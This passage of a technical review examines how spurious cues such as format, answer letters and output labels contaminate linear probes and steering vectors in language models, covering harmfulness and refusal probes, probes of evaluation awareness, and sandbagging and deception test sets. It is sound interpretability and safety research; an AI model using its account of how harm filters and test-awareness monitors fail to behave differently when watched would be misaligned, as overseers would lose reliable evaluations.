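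To test whether the probes respond to trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these as harmful. But this example also starts with "How to", like many harmful requests, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the trigger word from that of the opening phrase. Comparing each request with a version that has a milder verb would separate them.

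Changing the classifier didn't help. Logistic regression and a small neural network also scored 99% on the original requests and about 23% to 30% on the rewritten ones. The training data contained few if any harmless requests in the form of harmful ones, so no classifier had the examples it needed to learn to ignore the form. Probes on the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text, scored 94% to 98% on their own datasets, which suggests that simple cues separate the classes.

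The models did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a request was safe. Three models answered correctly for at least 99.2% of AdvBench, including Gemma-3-4b, on which the probes in the table had caught 34.2% or less. The model therefore had the information needed to classify requests that the probes missed. However, Wang and colleagues asked about the original datasets, so these results don't show how well the models would classify the rewritten requests.

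### Requests with a harmless twin

Wu and Wei avoid the two-source design by giving each harmful request a harmless twin. They started from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each request as a real person might type it, then write a twin with as many of the same words as possible. In one pair, the harmful version asks which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and the twin asks about stage money. When a word kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless requests, they included it in the other kind in later pairs, so that no single word would reveal the label.

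They built six datasets in this way, with up to a million examples each, and trained probes on models of different sizes. They give the most detail on the truth dataset, which pairs each Wikidata fact with a false version that uses another person's answer. With a million labels, the probe's error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the probe on the largest needed about 240. Error also fell with model size on the harm pairs.

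The effect of model size doesn't prove that the probes respond to harm. Size should matter less if the probes relied on the presence of particular words, because even a small model represents which words are in its input. But swapping words to make a twin can make the sentence slightly less natural, and larger models are better at detecting unnatural text.

Matched pairs can also test probes that weren't trained on them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares how such probes score 320 harmful requests from AdvBench and 250 harmless ones from XSTest with how they score matched pairs, including a main set of 70. The two requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar frame but differ in the action requested. A harmful request can score higher than its harmless partner even though harmful and harmless scores overlap across pairs.

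This overlap matters because a filter needs one cut-off for all requests. Suppose a probe gives a harmful request about weapons a score of 5 and its harmless partner a score of 3, but gives a harmful request about fraud a score of 1 and its harmless partner −1. The probe scores the harmful request higher in each pair, but a cut-off of 4 would miss the harmful request about fraud, and a cut-off of 0 would block the harmless request about weapons. Probes with this problem detect some of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but topic shifts their scores more than harmfulness does.

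### Harmfulness and refusal

A contrast between harmful and harmless requests can mix harm with refusal, even when the texts are carefully matched. Assistant models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe trained on this contrast might detect harm or might detect that the model is about to refuse.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying exceptions, meaning harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They took activations from three models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which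 average the exceptions resembled more.

At the last token of the request, activations for harmful requests the model answered and harmless requests it refused grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the last token of the full prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused. The token used to train a probe can therefore determine which of the two concepts it mostly detects.

The mean differences at the two places also pointed in different directions, with a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either one to a harmless request could make a model refuse. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmfulness direction should push the model towards "Certainly", while a refusal direction should push it towards "No". For harmless requests in Qwen2,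 the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

The experiment separates harmfulness from refusal better than it separates harmfulness from the source of the requests. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench, and the ordinary harmless ones came from Alpaca, so the harmfulness direction can contain the same differences in phrasing that Wang and colleagues' probes relied on.

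Tests on the exceptions give some idea of how much this matters. Zhao and colleagues classified requests by whether the model's activations at the end of the request were more similar to the harmful or the harmless average. This method correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless XSTest requests that the models had refused. The false alarm rate was much lower than Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, but the two groups used different models, layers and selections of requests. On harmful requests that the models had answered, accuracy was 93.9% for Llama 2 but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2.

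### Is a refusal direction only a topic direction?

Requests that models refuse also tend to be about different subjects from ordinary requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person. Most of the directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. These differences could come from the kinds of refusal or just from the topics of the prompts.

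To check whether topic explained the differences between the directions, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of each prompt without seeing the prompt's category or a list of topics. They then merged the labels into 18 subject areas. The largest, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of the prompts, and every refusal category covered many areas. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in 10. They conclude that topic alone can't explain the differences.

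Their result is evidence against a purely topic-based explanation, but topic could still contribute, because two categories can cover the same subjects in different proportions and a mean difference reflects those proportions. The check also compares the refusal categories with one another, not with the harmless prompts. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that pool affects all ten and could make them look more alike than they are.

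The source of the prompts doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Five categories came from one dataset, CoCoNot, but the direction from its safety prompts grouped with the safety directions from other datasets rather than with the directions from the other four CoCoNot categories.

Joad and colleagues also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and built new directions from the rewritten prompts. With a direction from rewritten safety prompts added, Gemma 2 cited its limited capabilities when refusing 26 times out of 50, up from 6. Directions from three other rewrites increased safety-based refusals by only 4 to 7 out of 50, and directions from another two had no measurable effect. The baseline was the model without steering, not the model steered with a direction from the original prompts, so these results don't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

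### Does the model register a test, or does the prompt look like one?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained mean-difference probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their contrast pairs, the user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. As in contrastive activation addition, the two copies of the question differ only in the answer letter, "(A)" for yes and "(B)" for no. Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters across the training data.

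Nguyen and colleagues tested the probes on prompts from evaluations and from real use. Their preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. They conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and not just spurious correlations.

Those controls rule out only two simple cues. A list of answer options, a fixed template or a textbook style could also mark a prompt as a test. A classifier trained on the full wording would have been a stronger baseline. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also classified some mathematics questions from real users as tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

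The probe later classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading dataset as test-like, along with 94% in a sandbagging dataset, 81% in a set of role-plays and 37% in a fourth set of deception tests. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety evaluations may seem artificial to the model. If the probe mainly detects format, however, the percentages reflect how the prompts are laid out.

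### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format independently of context. The design has four groups of prompts:

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.
- **Deployment, casual format:** the first messages of real conversations from ShareGPT.
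- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages in length, and removed answers that DeepSeek-V3 had accidentally filled in. She trained one probe on only those two groups, the usual contrast, and another on all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B.

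| Training data | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, casual | Deployment, casual | Deployment, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications depended almost completely on format. Changing from casual to benchmark format raised the share classified as evaluation by about 97 percentage points, averaged over the two contexts. Changing from deployment to evaluation context raised it by about 2 points, averaged over the two formats. For the probe trained on all four groups, the effects were about 3 points for format and 96 for context. Results were similar at the other layers.

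Tone didn't explain the first probe's errors. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal academic style but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluation.

### What four groups identify and two can't

Let x be +1 for evaluation and −1 for deployment, and let z be +1 for benchmark format and −1 for casual format. We can write the average activation of each group as

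average = m + x·c + z·f + x·z·i

Here m is the overall average, c is the effect of context and f is the effect of format. The vector i is their interaction, which is zero if format has the same effect in both contexts. Subtracting the average for casual deployment from the average for benchmark evaluation gives

2(c + f)

The usual contrast therefore reveals only the sum of the two effects, as in the two-number model when the cue always matches the label. With all four groups, there are four averages and four unknowns, and the context effect is

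c = ¼[(evaluation, benchmark) + (evaluation, casual) − (deployment, benchmark) − (deployment, casual)]

Each format appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the effect of format cancels. A similar sum gives f.

The formula also predicts how a mean-difference probe from the usual contrast should fail. If the interaction is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two training groups, the average score of a deployment prompt in benchmark format is proportional to

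(c + f)·(f − c) = ‖f‖² − ‖c‖²

For an evaluation prompt in casual format, the sign reverses. The probe gets both groups wrong if format has the larger effect, and right if context does. Devbunova used logistic regression, but her first probe failed on both groups in this way.

Crossing two factors separates them only from each other. Both of Devbunova's deployment groups came from ShareGPT, and neither evaluation group did. Any difference between ShareGPT and the other sources is therefore part of c, and the probe trained on all four groups may detect that difference. She tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same sources, so the test can't show whether it does.

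Two of her results suggest this concern is real. The probe classified every opening line from MuTual as evaluation, although a single line of dialogue gives little sign of a test. It also classified every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, even though both are benchmarks. Those prompts may look like user requests, with nothing to mark them as tests. Either way, her experiment is stronger evidence that the usual probe detects format than that the new one detects context. Testing the new probe on evaluation and deployment prompts from sources left out of training would be more informative.

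The same design would complete Wang and colleagues' experiment on harm, which tested harmful requests in their original structure and harmless requests in both that structure and a different one. The missing group is harmful requests in a different structure. If the probe flagged them, harmful content would be enough to trigger it. If it classified them as harmless, its flags would depend on how the requests were structured.

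### Matched pairs with an unmatched test

Another way to keep format differences out of the training data is to change only the words that indicate a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed the mean difference in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator.

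At the best layer of every model, the probe distinguished prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But the AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, and in the Nemotron model it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores makes the best-layer results somewhat optimistic.

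Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the two test sets differ in topic, style and length, but argue that such features are unlikely to dominate the probe because its training pairs are matched. Matching does prevent the probe from learning format as a difference between its training classes. But a model may represent "an evaluator is asking" and "this looks like a benchmark" along overlapping directions, since the two often occur together in the model's training data. Detecting format would then raise the probe's score on the test. So even with matched training pairs, the probe still needs a test in which format and context vary independently.

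The probe's scores were also only weakly related to what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues had another model judge whether each response showed awareness of a test, and the rank correlation with the probe's score was below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher maximum correlation than the probe did. These weak correlations don't prove that the probe is wrong, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no awareness, which left little variation to predict.

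### Do larger models rely less on format?

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain their reasoning. Another language model sorted the explanations by the cue they mentioned. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial details such as made-up websites. At around 12 billion parameters, about 60% did, and about 35% involved recognizing a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose.

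Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. They interpret this as a shift from relying on isolated cues to using the whole prompt. But influence spread over more tokens doesn't show that the larger model uses context, because format can also extend over a whole prompt.

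The explanations are also indirect evidence. Singh and Chaudhary note that a model's stated reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. A larger model may just be better at describing why a prompt looks like a test. Recognizing a benchmark from memory also differs from understanding the context, since it might fail on a test the model has never seen.

Their result is compatible with Devbunova's, because she measured what a probe learned from particular training data, and they studied the cues that models mention when asked. If they are right, c should grow relative to f as models get larger. A probe trained on the usual contrast would classify the rewritten ShareGPT messages correctly once the effect of context exceeded the effect of format. Repeating Devbunova's experiment on several sizes of one model family would test this directly.

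## What does a steering vector change when its pairs carry a spurious cue?

As the two-number model showed, a steering vector made from confounded pairs changes the cue along with the concept. Experiments on real models have found vectors that favour an answer letter, an output label or a gender as well as, or instead of, the behaviour they were meant to control. Average scores can hide this because most tests use the same format as the training pairs.

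### Measuring the effect question by question

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets. They made each vector from 40% of a dataset and tested it on another 50%. Most of the datasets consist of multiple-choice questions about a single trait or opinion, written by a language model.

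They measured the effect with *logits*, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For each test question, they did the following.

1. Take the logit of the answer letter that stands for the behaviour and subtract the logit of the other letter.
2. Repeat this with the steering vector multiplied by seven numbers from −1.5 to 1.5.
3. Fit a straight line to the seven results. Its slope is the question's *steerability*.

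A slope is positive when the vector pushes the model the intended way and negative when it pushes the model the opposite way. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages over a whole dataset, which can be positive even when many slopes are negative. In several of the 40 datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. For some traits, such as preferring small early rewards, the slopes formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes below zero.

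Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar results on 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. Steering lowered the logit difference for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

### Balanced letters with unbalanced effects

Tan and colleagues balanced the letters so that A and B stood for the behaviour equally often, and did the same for "Yes" and "No" in datasets with those options. The vectors still worked better for one letter than for the other. The vector for accepting a change to a neutral goal was more effective when the matching answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness was more effective when it was A. Most datasets with Yes/No options were easier to steer towards "Yes".

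These two cues explained a large share of the variation in steerability between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Answer position therefore doesn't fully account for the variation.

The letters could produce two clusters if the vector also affects which letter the model chooses. Suppose a vector has a real effect of 0.5 on the behaviour but also shifts answers towards the letter A by 0.8. Steerability is then 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 when A stands for the behaviour and 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 when B does. The average over a balanced test set is 0.5, although steering has the opposite of its intended effect on half the questions.

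Balancing the training data removes the letter from the mean difference only if the letter contributes equally in both kinds of question. If the model represents "A" more strongly when A is the answer that matches the behaviour, some of the letter's contribution remains. Alternatively, the vector may not contain the letter, and later layers may respond to the vector differently depending on the letter. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vector does contain it. Adding the vector to unrelated multiple-choice questions would help to test this, since a vector that contains the letter should make the model favour A there too.

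This differs from a model's preference for one answer position, which exists without steering. Researchers can correct for that preference by adjusting the answer scores, but the adjustment doesn't change how far a steering vector moves those scores.

### Where the vectors did transfer

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors after adding to the prompt a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one such sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans."

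Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked well on the altered ones (rank correlation 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen). Average steerability still fell, especially in Qwen, since a rank correlation can be high even if every vector gets weaker. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 with the difference in behaviour). This is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

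The altered prompts kept the questions in multiple-choice form, so a vector that partly favours "Yes" or A would also have transferred. The test is good evidence that the vectors still work when the instructions change, but weaker evidence that they represent the intended trait.

Steerability also correlated at 0.769 between the two models, although they differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Flawed questions would produce this correlation, but so would traits that all language models represent poorly.

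### A vector that only changes the label

A steering vector can also appear to fix a model's reasoning when it mainly changes which label the model outputs. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied natural language inference with only two labels, "entailment" and "contradiction", in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

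Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" to almost all of 16,384 questions, getting 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes, then added it at layer 13 of 16.

The paper describes the two groups in two ways. In one description, the groups include both entailment and contradiction questions, so the successes are nearly all entailments and the failures nearly all contradictions. In the other, both groups contain only contradictions, 100 that the model got right after seeing examples in the prompt and 100 that it got wrong. The second description fits the results better, because the vector pushed the model towards "contradiction". In both cases, the output label changes with success almost perfectly, as in the two-number model at ρ = 1,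 so the difference between right and wrong answers is also the difference between two output labels.

When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to types of question whose correct answer is "contradiction", accuracy rose to 100%, but a model that always answered "contradiction" would score the same. They therefore used a *cross-rule transfer* test, which applies the vector to related questions that use the same labels and that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time. Accuracy should stay high if the vector repairs the reasoning, but if it favours a label, the model should start giving that label where it's wrong.

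On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 wrong answers were "contradiction". A vector made from failures on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, lowered accuracy to 35.4% on questions the model had been getting right. Testing the model on unrelated tasks such as trivia, the usual check for side effects, would miss this because those tasks never require the model to choose between the two labels.

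### How strong is the evidence for a label preference?

Accuracy on the entailment questions could drop even if the vector represents the idea of contradiction and not just a label. Steering adds the same vector to every input, so if the vector were too strong, it could also make the model label entailments as contradictions.

Yuan and Vlachos got more specific evidence by varying when they steered the model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering only at the final label reproduced the full 100% recovery, while steering only during the reasoning recovered nothing. The vector must therefore have acted on the choice of label.

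They also compared steering with adding a constant to the logit of the favoured label. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the two methods had identical accuracy, but this was almost guaranteed because Llama gave every question the same label under both. On CLUTRR, a test of family relationships, Llama scored 50% before and after steering, although steering changed every answer.

Their results for different steering strengths are harder to reconcile with a pure label preference. They write that no strength restored the contradictions without ruining the entailments. But they also report 100% accuracy on the original task and on CLUTRR at strengths from 0.25 to 1, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test. In one place they say these scores cover only contradictions, in which case the entailments could have collapsed at every strength. If the scores cover all the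 questions, a weaker vector restored the contradictions without ruining the entailments. That could happen if the model already separated the two kinds of question internally but had its cut-off in the wrong place. Running cross-rule transfer at the weaker strengths would show which reading is correct.

Another model Yuan and Vlachos tested also fits their explanation poorly. Steering raised the score of a version of DeepSeek-R1 on CLUTRR from 0% to 100%. They say the model had been failing to write answers in the required format, and that the vector forced both the format and a label that happened to be right. But the test is balanced, so always giving one label would score only 50%. The vector may instead have fixed the format, letting the model give answers it could already work out.

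Yuan and Vlachos tested one alternative, using the first principal component as the vector instead of the mean difference, but accuracy on the entailment questions still fell, to 44.2%. They propose three other remedies without testing them: balancing successes and failures within each label, removing the label's direction from the vector, and adding examples with swapped labels. They also recommend measuring the cosine between the steering vector and the label directions in the model's output weights, but leave that to later work.

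### An age vector that also changes gender

Spurious cues are easier to notice in pictures. Image generators turn a text prompt into activations that guide the picture, so people can steer the picture by adding a vector to those activations. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) gives an example of an age vector made from pairs such as "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man". Using this vector to make a person look older also changed the person's gender.

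To fix this, they ask a language model for balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and average only the activations of the words that name the concept, here "young" and "old". In their sample pictures, the new vector changes age with less effect on gender. They don't measure the difference, and because they made both changes together, the pictures don't show how much each contributed. With biased pairs, using only the activation of "old" might not be enough, since it can also carry information from the words around it.

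Steering could have a similar side effect in a language model. In TruthfulQA, true answers open with a negation more often than false ones, so a truthfulness vector made from it might make a model more likely to begin with "No". A benchmark score alone wouldn't show this, so someone would also have to count the negations.

### What predicts reliable steering?

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. The first is *directional agreement*, the cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. If it's high for most pairs, they all point roughly the same way. The second is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Their measure, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* sets out in full, is

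d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

where the means and variances are those of the positive and negative activations projected onto the steering vector. A d′ of 2 means that the class averages are two standard deviations apart. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

Both measures would also be high for a consistent cue. The table shows their values in the two-number model for three ways of arranging the cue within pairs. Here c = (1, 0), s = (0, 3), and the noise in each number has variance 1.

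| Cue within each pair | Steering vector | Average agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both texts | (2, 0) | 0.71 | 2 |
| Goes with the true text in half the pairs and the false text in the other half | (2, 0) | 0.31 | 2 |
| Always goes with the true text | (2, 6) | 0.97 | 6.3 |

The dataset in the last row produces the most contaminated vector but scores best on both measures. The cue lengthens every difference in the same direction, so noise changes their direction less, and it also moves the classes further apart. Balancing the cue, as in the middle row, cleans the vector but lowers agreement, because some differences now point towards one value of the cue and some towards the other. Someone who chose between these datasets by agreement would therefore pick the one that produces the most contaminated vector.

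The measures still help predict whether a vector will have a consistent effect. Low agreement suggests that the pairs differ in many ways, or that the model has no single direction for the behaviour. But high agreement can't show which consistent difference the vector contains.

Getting nearly the same vector from new samples doesn't rule out a spurious cue either. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 200 to 500 samples of one prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. When they kept the same questions but changed the prompts, for example by adding instructions or worked examples, the similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from the seven prompt types still steered about equally well on average. They may share a component that drives the behaviour, with much of the rest coming from the prompt. Alternatively, different directions may produce the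 same answer letter.

### Balancing and varying the pairs

To balance a cue, researchers must know what it is and be able to identify it in every text. They may also need examples that hardly exist, as with the label confound. If successes and failures include both labels equally, half the moves from failure to success go towards "contradiction" and half towards "entailment", so the label cancels. But Llama got only about 31 of the 11,427 entailments wrong. Balancing the labels would therefore mean averaging over very few natural failures or using artificial ones, which might introduce new cues. The same shortage would arise whenever a model's errors fall almost entirely in one class.

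The answer letters also show that balancing the number of examples for each value of a cue doesn't guarantee equal effects. Researchers still need to compare the vector's effect across those values, because an average over the whole test set won't reveal a difference.

Researchers need to know less about particular cues if they vary the pairs. They can write pairs in several formats, use different kinds of instructions, or combine statements with their opposites. Cues that differ between sets of pairs then partly cancel, even if nobody has identified them. But any cue shared by all the sets remains, and researchers must still know which variations leave the concept unchanged. Variation can also weaken the vector if the model represents the concept differently in each set, as may have happened when Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones.

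### Removing a known cue's direction

If researchers know the direction of a cue, they can subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along it. For a steering vector v and a cue direction s, the result is

v − ((v·s)/(s·s))·s

In the two-number model with s = (0, 3), this turns (2, 6) into (2, 0), which is exactly the concept. It requires a good estimate of s, which must come from other texts where the cue changes and the concept doesn't.

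Removal is less precise when the two directions overlap. If s is (1, 3), the fully confounded mean difference is 2(c + s) = (4, 6), and the formula gives (1.8, −0.6). That equals 2c − 0.2s, so the repaired vector pushes slightly towards the opposite value of the cue. Yuan and Vlachos suspect that nearly all of their vector lies along the label direction. If so, removing that direction would leave little to steer with.

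It also isn't easy to find an unknown cue by taking the vector apart. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks an activation into many features, some of which people can interpret. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave one a steering vector for corrigibility and then a vector of zeros, and the strongest features were almost the same. The autoencoder is designed for ordinary activations, which are much longer than steering vectors and contain components that subtraction removes. It also can't represent a feature that the vector reduces.

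### Averages that resist corrupted pairs

Some datasets contain bad pairs among mostly good ones because an automatic generator failed, someone swapped the labels or an attacker inserted other material. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how such pairs affect steering vectors for six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They made each vector from 800 pairs and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in three ways.

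- **Random text:** They replaced pairs with strings of random characters. The steering vector became shorter, but its direction hardly changed, and the effect on steering was small.
- **Swapped labels:** They exchanged the positive and negative answers. Steering got clearly worse once more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped.
- **Another behaviour:** They replaced pairs with ones made for a different behaviour. This changed the vector's direction and could make the model show the inserted behaviour.

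Swapping some of the labels shortens a mean-difference vector. If a share q of the pairs is reversed, the expected vector is (1 − 2q) times the original, so it keeps 60% of its length at q = 0.2 and 20% at q = 0.4. Its direction stays the same apart from noise. Anderson and colleagues set the steering strength using clean data and kept it fixed, so increasing it could recover much of the lost steering effect. Overall, they found that steering tolerated 10–20% corruption fairly well.

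To reduce the damage, they replaced each class's ordinary average with a *robust mean*, which limits the influence of unusual points. The best method, from Lee and Valiant (2022), starts from the ordinary average and gives activations less weight the further they lie outside the central region. When the corruption was random text, the resulting vectors matched those from clean data up to 30% corruption. The method also helped with swapped labels and with inserted behaviours whose vectors pointed roughly the opposite way. Most other robust methods they tried didn't help.

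Results were less consistent when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one. For example, when pairs about seeking power were inserted into a dataset about cooperating with other AIs, the vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.80. Because the activations overlap in such cases, the method may remove good examples along with bad ones. The inserted pairs sometimes even improved steering towards the intended behaviour, perhaps because they made the data more varied.

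Robust averaging doesn't require anyone to identify the bad pairs or the cue, but most of the data must be clean and the bad examples must lie far from the rest. A spurious cue can violate both conditions. If every pair contains the cue, it doesn't make any of them an outlier, so the robust mean keeps it.

If the cue has a few exceptions, the method could even make the vector worse. Suppose the cue matches the label in 90% of the texts in the two-number model, so ρ is 0.8 and the ordinary mean difference is (2, 4.8). The other 10% separate the cue from the concept, but they're also the furthest from their class average, so discarding them as outliers would change the vector to (2, 6).

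## If a probe and a steering vector agree, do they corroborate each other?

Researchers often show that a direction works both as a probe and as a steering vector, and treat each result as support for the other. Together the two results rule out some alternative explanations, but both could still reflect a spurious cue in the contrast pairs that produced them.

Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. A probe can succeed with information that the model never uses. For example, a model might represent a sentence's length accurately even if length doesn't affect whether it answers TRUE. Steering shows an effect on the model's answers, but a strong push in almost any direction disturbs a model, so the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the concept. If one direction both classifies new texts correctly and moves the answers as intended, the simplest explanation seems to be that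 the model represents the concept along that direction and uses it.

However, the two results show only that the model represents and uses some difference between the two groups of training texts. In the two-number model where the cue always matches the label, the probe and the steering vector share a direction that lies mostly along the cue. The probe still classifies similar texts almost perfectly. Steering also works if the cue affects the answers researchers measure, even if the concept has no effect on them.

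Suppose we initially thought the direction was as likely to represent the cue as the concept. Both explanations predict that the probe and the vector will work, so seeing them work gives us no reason to favour either.

### How often should two classifiers agree?

We can measure how much two classifiers depend on each other by counting how often they agree. Suppose one labels 90% of statements correctly and the other 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of statements and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. With only two possible labels, they agree in exactly those cases, so they should agree 74% of the time. For accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is

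ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Given only their accuracies, the classifiers could agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of the statements. If they agree on a share A, they are both wrong on (1 + A − a − b)/2 of all the statements. The table shows what this means for someone who relies on the answers they agree on.

| Agreement | Both right | Both wrong | Shared answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (independent errors) | 72% | 2% | 97% |
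| 84% | 77% | 7% | 92% |
| 90% (the maximum) | 80% | 10% | 89% |

If the two classifiers' accuracies stay the same, the more often they agree, the less their agreement corroborates an answer. In the bottom row, the weaker classifier is wrong whenever the stronger one is, so an answer they share is slightly less reliable than the stronger classifier's answers overall, which are right 90% of the time.

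Extra agreement can also arise without a shared flaw, because some statements are easier than others. Suppose both classifiers are always right on half the statements, and on the other half they are right 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their overall accuracies are 90% and 80%, and they agree on 78% of the statements, compared with the 74% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a shared flaw by comparing agreement on statements of similar difficulty, or by checking whether the shared errors are concentrated where a suspected cue points to the wrong label.

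The same calculation works for a probe and a steering vector. For each test question, researchers would record whether the probe scored the true answer higher and whether steering moved the model towards it.

### Two unsupervised methods with the same input

Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison for contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the first principal component of the differences within pairs. In every case they tested, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The principal component doesn't use the consistency rule, so they concluded that the rule contributes little to CCS.

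They also cite Emmons's estimate that the simpler method is 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. This ratio of accuracies slightly overstates how close the simpler method comes to CCS, because guessing already scores 50%. By Burns and colleagues' averages, the principal component achieves about 95% of CCS's improvement over guessing. The agreement result adds to Emmons's point, because similar averages alone wouldn't show that the methods find the same thing. Each method could be right about different questions.

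The agreement doesn't add much evidence, because easy questions would also raise it and the calculation doesn't account for them. Schouten and Bloem provided more direct evidence by removing each part of the CCS objective in turn. They also found datasets where CCS worked but the principal component was close to chance, so the two methods don't always find the same direction.

Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, future methods with other motivations may have the same problems. The shared input could also explain the similarity. Both methods get the same normalized activations from the same pairs, so a feature that dominates the input for one also dominates it for the other. For example, two probes that both sort film reviews by whether the prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed" agree on every review, although each is right about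 the sentiment only half the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only half the reviews.

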